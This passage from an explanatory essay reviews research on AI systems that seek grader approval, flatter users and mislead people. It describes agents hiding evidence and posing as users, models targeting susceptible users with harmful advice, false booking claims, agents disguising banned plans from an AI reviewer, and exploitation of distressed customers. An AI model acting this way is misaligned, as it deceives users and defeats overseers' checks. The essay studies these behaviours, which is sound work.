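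This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a system seek its grader's approval. It comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the copies in unintended ways. The team also tested the method on models deliberately trained to please one particular party. It usually identified that party, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. The team warns that a small difference on a new model could mean only that the training on the documents hadn't worked.

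The result doesn't meet Turner's conditions for being proved wrong, because the models followed what they took to be the grader's wishes without trying to alter the signal. But it does undermine a more comfortable reading of his essay, that trained systems have no interest in the feedback process. Højmark and colleagues also argue, much as Demski does, that training can't penalise a strategy of correctly anticipating the grader, because a model that does this earns high reward. Their experiments don't test this argument. The researchers add that punishing such a model may only change its beliefs about what earns reward in that setting.

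There is also evidence that models are sometimes aware of being graded, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, distinguishes from seeking reward. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of this awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

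It isn't clear how much of this remains in the models people use. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released version of o3 scored lower than two of its training snapshots, possibly because of the safety training in between. That training may have removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human judgements, warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarises his reasoning that training gives an AI an incentive to get high scores instead of teaching it to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator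 is looking for, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

The second claim agrees with the experiments on o3 and GPT-5.5. The three-year forecast is Christiano's judgement, and it depends on many things besides reward, including how fast capabilities grow and whether developers slow down.

Christiano also described an incident from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. In Field's account, the agent was trying to complete its assignment and showed no sign of thinking about a reward. An agent with any goal may have a reason to mislead a person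 whose judgement could keep it from reaching that goal.

### If systems pursue reward only some of the time

The evidence fits neither an agent that always maximises reward nor one that is indifferent to it. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, so a model might follow ordinary ideas of helpfulness in conversation but think about its grader when a task resembles its training. If the cleaning robot behaves this way, several earlier conclusions about penalties have to change.

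The payoff model no longer predicts what the robot will do on a typical day. If a causal influence diagram has a path from the robot to the supervisor's beliefs, a reward-seeking robot could exploit that influence, but this robot may never try. When it does pursue reward, the threshold for the detection probability and the value of going unnoticed are the same as before.

A supervisor can easily miss the days when the robot pursues reward. If there is one such day in a hundred, a supervisor who examines 50 days at random has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of them. At the rate of tampering that Denison and colleagues found, a tester would need about 2,200 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. One case may do lasting harm, because a robot that deletes old verdicts or persuades the supervisor to distrust a good instrument keeps the benefit even on days when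 it isn't thinking about reward.

The supervisor's mistakes matter even when the robot has no interest in points. If it happens to do something that gives her too good an impression, and she rewards it, training makes that behaviour more likely. Her penalties likewise discourage only the kinds of tampering she notices, so other kinds can become more common. Hochberg's model of concealed cheating relies on this kind of selection, so Turner's objection doesn't refute it as long as concealed cheating sometimes occurs.

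On Turner's view, penalties could help prevent even a hack that the supervisor can never detect. If early punishments have given the robot an aversion to tampering itself, it may refrain even when it is certain that nobody will find out. In the payoff model, no penalty, however large, would deter such a hack.

A designer could look for this aversion by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. One copy of the robot's software would learn from invented documents that the supervisor punishes tampering, and another would learn that she has stopped checking. Both sets of documents would make clear that she still objects to it. If the second copy tampers much more, the penalty has been working as a deterrent and will work only while the robot expects her to catch it. If both copies leave the register alone, the aversion may be real, provided the second copy believed its documents.

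## Reading the experiments on models trained with human approval

In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained the simulated robot hand mentioned earlier to grasp a ball by asking people which of two video clips showed the better attempt. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to hold the ball.

Some of the hand's movements happened to look like a grasp from the camera's position. People preferred those clips, so training made the movements more frequent. The hand didn't need any notion of a viewer for this to happen. This is *selected influence*, in which behaviour that misleads people becomes common because it has earned approval. In *planned influence*, an agent predicts how an action will change someone's judgement and takes the action for that reason.

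A robot that training has given a habit of sweeping dirt behind the storeroom door can earn the same approval as one that plans where to hide dirt, so a supervisor can't tell them apart from their scores. The difference matters when she changes how she checks. If she starts looking behind the door, the first robot will keep sweeping dirt there until further training changes the habit, but the second can choose a new hiding place the same evening.

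### How approval favours agreeable answers

In language models, the best-studied effect of this kind is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes it more common. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model agrees with it in a fraction p of its answers and corrects it in the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every agreeing answer have the reward r₁ and every correcting answer the reward r₀. Training that seeks reward but keeps the model close to its starting point changes the fraction of agreeing answers to

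p e^(βr₁) / (p e^(βr₁) + (1 − p) e^(βr₀)),

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards.

If agreeing answers score one point higher than others, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that people prefer them about 73 per cent of the time. A model that agrees 20 per cent of the time at first will come to agree 40 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 83 per cent when β is 3. A moderate preference among raters can therefore lead the model to agree most of the time.

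Real answers vary in quality, so the result depends on how the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers compares with the average among correcting answers. When β is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can determine the result.

When β is small, a few strong objections can have the opposite effect. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth. If the reward model fits these preferences exactly, the direction depends on the average log-odds, which is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09. The reward then slightly favours correction, even though raters lean toward agreement in most pairs. Raters can therefore do much to counter flattery by almost always rejecting the worst of it.

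Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing replies above correcting ones. They took factual questions, added a cue such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and scored the correcting replies higher on the rest.

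They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest. This procedure never changes the model, so selection alone was enough to cause the increase, without the model learning anything about its raters in the process.

The researchers propose penalizing agreement with false beliefs just enough to stop training from increasing it. In the example above, the penalty would be one point, which cancels the lead and returns the model to 20 per cent. Applying the penalty requires a way to detect agreement, but users often imply a belief without stating it, and a reply can endorse a belief by omission. A model trained against an imperfect detector may also exploit the detector's errors. The researchers proved that their penalty changes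 the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't test it in training.

They also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate the answers to their own questions, as chatbot users do when they press a thumbs-up button, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that matches it.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Agreeing with a user is a simple way to win approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training could also make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each program. They paid the judges more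 for correct verdicts and didn't tell them whether an output came from before or after training.

For the questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. For the programming tasks, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

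| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | Wrong outputs people accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The question-answering model had learned to invent statistics and quotations that its judges found convincing. The programs had become harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

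In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the question-answering experiment, which weaken these results as evidence that ordinary training on approval teaches models to mislead people. The code had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 per cent of the time.

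They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

Chandna and colleagues blame the reward hacking entirely on the missing text, but this doesn't fit one of their own runs. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as reward rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the lack of reasoning may explain part of the hacking.

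They didn't repeat the study with human judges, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. So the original finding still stands that human judges accepted more of the wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues trained. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in well-run training.

In terms of the earlier payoff model, the faulty experiment had reduced T, the reward for honest work, almost to zero. A model that can't find the right answer can still make a wrong one sound better. Developers who train on approval therefore need to check that the model and its judges have enough information to do the task properly before considering any penalty for misleading people.

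### Training on simulated users

The model in that experiment had little information about its raters. A chatbot's users reveal much more about themselves, and they may reward replies that are bad for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on such feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Micah Carroll, who co-led this study, has also criticized Wen and colleagues' experiment.

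The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model toward the best-rated sixteenth and away from the worst-rated sixteenth. They did this in four settings, with conversations of one or two turns.

| Setting | What raised the ratings | What the model learned |
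|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the wish and sometimes advise on carrying it out |
| Booking a trip or an event | Silence about the booking tool's failure, which the user couldn't see | To claim that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user going ahead, because the simulation made the experience pleasant | To leave out the drawbacks and urge the user on |
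| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with any position, however extreme |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had behaved well in nearly all cases beforehand. Similar training had similar effects on three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

Real users would not all reward encouragement to gamble or steal, so the researchers repeated the first setting with a mixture of users, most of whom gave sensible ratings. The model was given a short description of each user that hinted at whether they were gullible or independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give it to them and to treat everyone else properly.

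A tester who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal it either, because the model scored the same on them as it had before training.

The first of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour did not fall by much. The model's benchmark scores did improve, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the remedy was working.

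The second remedy was to use another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before they could serve as good examples. In the payoff model, this cancels the forged points without subtracting a penalty. In a harsher version, the researchers trained the model away from the rejected conversations instead of discarding them, which is close to pressing the penalty button. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version, including the harsher one, was clearly the best.

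In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model learned instead to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let much of this steering through, even though its input showed that the booking tool had failed and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. Penalising the visible signs of reward hacking can leave the hacking in place and make it harder to detect.

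The failure in the other settings was less expected. In conversations about personal problems or politics, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, and those left in the training data were mild. The model still learned to give harmful replies, apparently by extrapolating from the borderline ones that the filter had let through. A supervisor could therefore catch nearly every serious offence and still train the agent toward serious offences by approving minor ones.

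These results depend on simulated users whom the researchers set up to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show what training on such feedback does, but not how many real people give it. The models also date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Training gave the model no way to make lasting changes to what users valued. The model instead exploited the way users already judged replies, so Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and avoid the term "feedback tampering".

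### Approval from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company withdrew it within days. It first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

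Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was not an independent check on the model, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped train it. If a robot had learned to please its supervisor, asking her whether she was pleased would not reveal the problem. The testers' unease did not depend on that kind of approval, and it turned out to be better evidence than the trial.

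Unlike the simulations, this case involved a very large number of real users. But the evidence is one company's account of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so how much that reward contributed remains uncertain. The account contains no evidence that the model planned to influence anyone. Users tend to approve of agreeable answers, and training on that approval is enough to explain what happened.

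Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic data, covering 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase engagement and compared versions in seven-day tests on random groups of users. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement.

Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored it higher in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, above the usual 50 to 65 per cent, but one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7 per cent. With real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. Comparing the two reward models resembles Hochberg's proposal for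 a second monitor.

The team also trained models to predict which replies would earn a thumbs-up, but in the end used the predictions only to help choose training examples. Nie and colleagues regard the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

A drop in engagement revealed the problem with version 12, because users liked its replies less than the reward model had predicted. Engagement would not reveal the problem if a model flattered people and they enjoyed it. Version 11 increased the depth of engagement by 18.2 per cent, and we can't tell from the published figures whether it helped those users more or only pleased them more.

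### What further training can repair

Developers have become much better at reducing failures that they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 took over the search for remedies for ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each failure, the agents devised training methods for a small open model and tried to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks without damaging its general abilities.

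For all ten failures, the top-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing mostly kept working in simulated conversations of up to five turns, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures those researchers had addressed, though the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

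In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. On a test covering all ten failures, the early version trained this way scored 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

This is a far better outcome than Williams and colleagues got from their safety data. One likely reason is that their model kept earning reward for harmful replies throughout, so the safety examples had to compete with that reward. Chen and colleagues trained against specific failures with no opposing reward. They didn't test whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Breadth of measurement also mattered, because the improvement didn't carry over to other benchmarks when the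 agents worked on only one.

Training on human feedback may also correct misbehaviour only in the situations it covers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as attempting sabotage. Training on human feedback with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in tests that resembled chats, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent, though more varied training did better.

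These results support penalizing failures that a supervisor can define and test in many forms, including in the settings where the agent will work. They are less useful for failures nobody has described. Chen and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve.

### Whether the influence was planned

The strongest hint of planning in the approval experiments is that Williams and colleagues' model singled out susceptible users. To look for an explanation, the researchers gave the trained model a private space to reason before it replied. Its reasoning nearly always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate the user for that supposed benefit. But the model had not used such a space during training, and written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. The researchers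 suspect that training distorted the model's reasoning so that it justified whatever had earned reward.

Another of their experiments favours a simpler explanation, which is that training taught the model to give one kind of reply to one kind of cue. They removed the hints about gullibility, so that the two groups of users differed only in their favourite colour, red or blue. Only the users who liked red rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to target them faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Liking red doesn't suggest that someone is easy to manipulate, so the model can't have worked out its targets from an understanding of people.

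Current models can tailor pressure to a person without such training if someone gives them a goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. For example, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. One model recommended the refund every time until it received the instruction to promote the voucher, and then cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

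Fourteen of the models pushed the option they had been told to promote, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. Among nine open models, the rate of such exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned money trouble than when they said money was no issue. Admitting to little knowledge of the subject lowered the rate by 3.4 points. GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the hidden goal. Because the operator supplied the goal, the experiment shows that models can exploit customers and often will on request, but not that training on approval leads them to do so unprompted. The experiment also didn't measure whether real customers gave in. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies that question with volunteers.

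Chen and colleagues' automated researchers came closer to planning of their own accord. They aimed for high scores, but an AI reviewer had to approve their methods first. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, and in eight of those the agent tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer by disguising it. One agent, discussing a forbidden kind of training example, wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of the eight attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. In these cases the agent considered what its reviewer would believe and shaped its description to suit, although the reviewer was an AI rather than a human.

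The experiments on approval are evidence of selected influence. They don't rule out planning, but their results don't require it. Clearer signs of planning come from agents that already had a goal, such as making a sale or placing on a leaderboard, when a customer or reviewer was an obstacle to it. Højmark and colleagues' o3 snapshots, which kept or broke a promise depending on what they believed the grader wanted, are an intermediate case because they adapted to the grader without trying to change its judgment.

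A similar experiment could show whether a model trained on approval deceives its users out of habit or by planning. Researchers could use invented documents to teach one copy of the model that its users now check bookings themselves, then see what it does when a booking fails. If the copy keeps telling the same lie, it has a habit that training selected. If it switches to a deception those users wouldn't catch, before any further training, it is planning how to deceive them.

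## Choosing the ingredients of a definition of manipulation

A supervisor can penalise a booking assistant for saying that a failed booking succeeded, because the statement is false whether it came from habit or planning. But true statements can also mislead people, so the supervisor needs another way to decide which of those to penalise.

Suppose the cleaning robot suggests to its supervisor that inspections waste her time. It tells her, truthfully, that the last 60 took 30 hours and found no tampering. It doesn't mention that it left the register alone on those days only because it expected her to inspect. She cuts the inspections to one a month. If this lowers the chance of detection enough, the robot can expect more reward from tampering than from cleaning.

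A scheduling program with nothing to gain might send her the same two figures in a routine report. A usable definition has to explain what, if anything, makes the robot's message worse than the program's.

### What philosophers count as manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with a man who has failed to change a woman's mind by giving her reasons. He might then exaggerate the advantages of his plan, nag her, make her feel guilty, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People often call all of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

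One suggestion is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Taken literally, this excludes every tactic on the list, since someone who gives in to nagging, for example, has still thought about it. A looser version, which counts any influence that isn't rational, includes too much. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet may tell smokers nothing new, and smart clothes at a job interview are poor evidence of someone's everyday behavior, but neither is obviously manipulative.

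The robot's message doesn't bypass the supervisor's reason, because she makes a sensible calculation from the figures she has. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a more extreme case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. James will inherit a fortune when Jacques dies, and he knows that Jacques would see no reason to live if God did not exist. James gives him rational arguments against God's existence, and Jacques kills himself. The plan worked only because Jacques could follow the arguments, so if James manipulated him, manipulation doesn't always bypass reason.

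Massimo Renzo, another philosopher, holds that manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. This covers the robot, because the supervisor has a good reason to keep inspecting and the message leads her away from it. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) proposes a similar account for law and policy, in which many cases of manipulation are influences that don't respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He admits that this is a bit too broad, since people who condescend to others also fail to respect that capacity.

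To test whether an AI's influence bypasses reason, researchers could give some people extra time to reflect and see whether the effect shrinks. The effect of a false deadline probably would, since it works by hurrying people, but the effect of the robot's message wouldn't, because people can't work out the missing fact by thinking longer about two figures.

The missing fact is central if manipulation is a kind of trickery. On this account, a manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. True statements can do this, as when Sunstein's seller stresses to a naive buyer that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, although it will clearly need many in the next six months. The robot's report is likewise accurate about the past, but the supervisor uses it to predict what will happen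 when she stops inspecting.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of language models, uses a definition that covers such cases. Under this definition, a model manipulates people if it distorts, withholds or structures information in ways that undermine an informed decision. *CogManip* (2026), which tests models in longer conversations, also counts concealing facts as manipulation.

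An engineer could check for trickery by giving the supervisor the missing fact and asking whether she would still cut the inspections. But every report leaves things out, and the supervisor would have no time to inspect if she read everything the robot records. An omission matters if the fact would have changed her decision, but the engineer can't test that without already knowing the fact. In this case, the reason for the clean record may be visible only in the robot's own software.

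A third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. This account covers nagging and peer pressure, which trickery doesn't explain because people may know exactly what is going on. Such pressure is fairly easy to measure in an AI. A tester can turn down a suggestion, then count how often the model returns to it and note any bad consequences the model says refusal will have.

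The robot's single message puts no pressure on the supervisor, since she can ignore it without consequence. If the robot raised the subject every evening until she gave in, the count would rise, but so would the count for a robot that kept reporting a gas leak. Emotional appeals can be legitimate too. Sunstein imagines a girl who cries because her mother won't come to her school play. If the tears are sincere, the mother learns something from them that she should take into account.

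Some philosophers accept that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, and others doubt that any definition covers all of it. Robert Noggle has tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that every manipulator induces a mistake. On his view, people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their better judgement.

In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk looks instead at why an influencer chose a method. He calls influence manipulative if the influencer aims at some effect and didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to people. One of his examples, also from Gorin, is a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects them to win her the election. She doesn't care whether her methods show voters any real reasons, so she would switch to another method if it worked better.

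Klenk's account of manipulation refers to an influence's function instead of anyone's intention, so it can apply to software. A video recommender's function is to keep people watching, and it may offer an extremist video if that works.

This account distinguishes the robot from the scheduling program, even though both may leave the supervisor with the same false belief. The robot selected its two figures because they would reduce inspections, while the program selected them because its designers thought she would find them useful. Klenk suggests comparing the method a system chose with the one it would have chosen to reveal reasons. An engineer could ask a copy of the robot to tell the supervisor whatever she needs to decide well about inspections. If the copy mentions deterrence and the robot doesn't, the robot's message probably had another purpose.

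The account may cover too much. A chatbot trained on users' ratings arguably has the function of winning approval, so even its complete and accurate answers might count as manipulative. Klenk acknowledges that avoiding such an overly broad classification of generative AI is a key challenge. A penalty for indifference could punish a model's good answers as heavily as its bad ones, and so would not steer the model toward the good ones.

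### Incentive and intent

AI researchers have looked for ingredients that apply even when no designer wanted a system to manipulate anyone. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find difficulties with all four ingredients they discuss: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

Designers can use the causal influence diagrams described earlier to check whether an AI has an incentive to influence people. The robot has such an incentive, because tampering becomes worthwhile when inspections are rare.

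A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never act on it. A language model may also manipulate people because it imitates manipulative writing in its training data, and an analysis of its reward alone wouldn't reveal this. Some incentives to influence people are harmless or even necessary. For example, a program that chooses mathematics exercises is supposed to change what students believe.

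The diagram can also be hard to draw. It needs separate nodes for a person's beliefs and preferences, which may be hard to tell apart, and the system may represent the world in quite different terms. The diagram also can't help a supervisor tell manipulative messages from honest ones, because the robot gains from fewer inspections even when it gives her a full and fair account.

Intent is supposed to distinguish systems that reliably act on such an incentive from those that do so by accident. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't imply that an AI has a mind like a person's, or that its designers are no longer responsible.

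They discuss two definitions that would make this more exact, one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and one by Ashton. They also consider Kenton and colleagues' test for identifying agents.

| Proposal | What it requires | How to check the robot's message |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | The system took the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its goals better | Find out what the robot expected to earn by staying silent or by telling her everything |
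| Ashton | The system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that the action would cause it, and benefited from it | Confirm that the robot can see whether she turns up, and find out whether it predicted that she would come less often |
| Kenton and colleagues | The system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects | Arrange for her inspections to have no effect on its points, and see whether it still brings them up |

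The first two require knowing what the system predicts and values. In a language model, this information is usually hidden inside the network, and researchers can't yet extract it reliably. The third requires only an experiment, similar to the one suggested earlier for telling a habit from a plan.

Even a clear result doesn't show what the robot intended. It may have been trying to reduce inspections without trying to give the supervisor a false belief. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks this can be enough for manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that people can manipulate others by aiming to get them to do something while being reckless about the means, and that they may not be aware of it.

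A penalty that required intent might leave most of the misleading behaviour in the experiments on approval unpunished, because selection alone could explain most of it. But a definition without intent may cover too much. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that happens on a manipulative action while trying out actions during training. They think a definition that counted this as manipulation would be too lax, since the system doesn't behave that way consistently.

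*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same notion of intent to interpret a proposed European ban on techniques that are "purposefully" manipulative. The paper distinguishes chance occurrences from a systematic pattern that brings about an outcome. One selective report from the robot would be weak evidence of such a pattern, but fifty reports that all leave out the case for inspecting would be much stronger evidence, even if nobody could find a plan in the robot's software.

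Intent matters less for a training penalty than for a law, because a court has to decide whether someone deserves blame, while a developer mostly wants manipulation to become rarer. The developer can penalise a misleading habit without calling it intentional.

### Covertness and harm

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adapts this idea to AI, defining manipulation as covertly steering users toward an objective they don't know about. Nagging is a possible counterexample, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Carroll and colleagues still think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and willingly accept it, and coercion if people know about it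 but don't accept it.

The supervisor knows that the robot is talking to her about inspections, and she can check both figures. She may not know that it gains from fewer inspections, or that her visits kept it away from the register. Carroll and colleagues note that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating. They see no general way to decide which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert.

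Researchers could ask the supervisor what she thinks the robot is trying to do, but her answer might be wrong, and the question might make her more likely to say that the robot was influencing her. A less direct method is to test how well she understands the robot, for instance by asking her to predict its behaviour. If she predicts that it will tamper with the register once she stops inspecting, the two figures are unlikely to mislead her.

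More openness would help her, but the robot could easily avoid a penalty for covertness alone. It could end every message with a note that its reward depends on her inspections, and after a few weeks she might stop reading the note.

Harm is what people most want to prevent. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms people if, on balance, they would have been better off without it. By this test, the supervisor may have gained from the robot's message, since it saves her several hours a month. If the robot later tampers with the register, the loss may fall on her employer. Any such loss would come after the message, so she can't use it to judge the message when she hears it.

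People can also object to manipulation that helps them. In a hypothetical example from the Stanford entry, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may have been right to do it, but it seems it would have been better to help her another way. Measuring harm also requires a baseline for how the person would have changed anyway and a judgement about which changes are bad. People with different politics won't agree on that judgement.

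*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) separates "process harm", which is damage to the way a person makes a decision, from "outcome harm", which is any harm that follows from the decision. It defines manipulative output as output that is likely to change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in a way that is likely to degrade their decision-making. This definition requires neither intent nor a bad result. Whether it covers the robot's message depends on whether a selection of true facts can misrepresent the situation.

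### Counting techniques and measuring their effects

Google DeepMind used this separation in its March 2026 study of Gemini 3 Pro, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The study defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason. It measured how often the model used manipulative techniques, as a proxy for process harm, and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed, as a proxy for outcome harm. Neither measurement tests whether the manipulation was deliberate, although the definition requires it.

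The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements, and marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. These instructions also required manipulative techniques in half of the conversations, and forbade deceiving people or inventing information in the other half.

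Afterwards, participants marked their view again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, for example, and could give up part of a bonus payment for a donation, an investment or a trial of a supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

An AI judge searched the public policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, maligning other people, and making participants doubt their own perception. At least one technique appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a goal to pursue.

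The effects on participants followed a different pattern:

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved further toward the side they already favoured | Both kinds of conversation beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the instructions to manipulate added to the effect | Conversations without those instructions did worse than the cards |
| Switched sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Only conversations with those instructions beat the cards |
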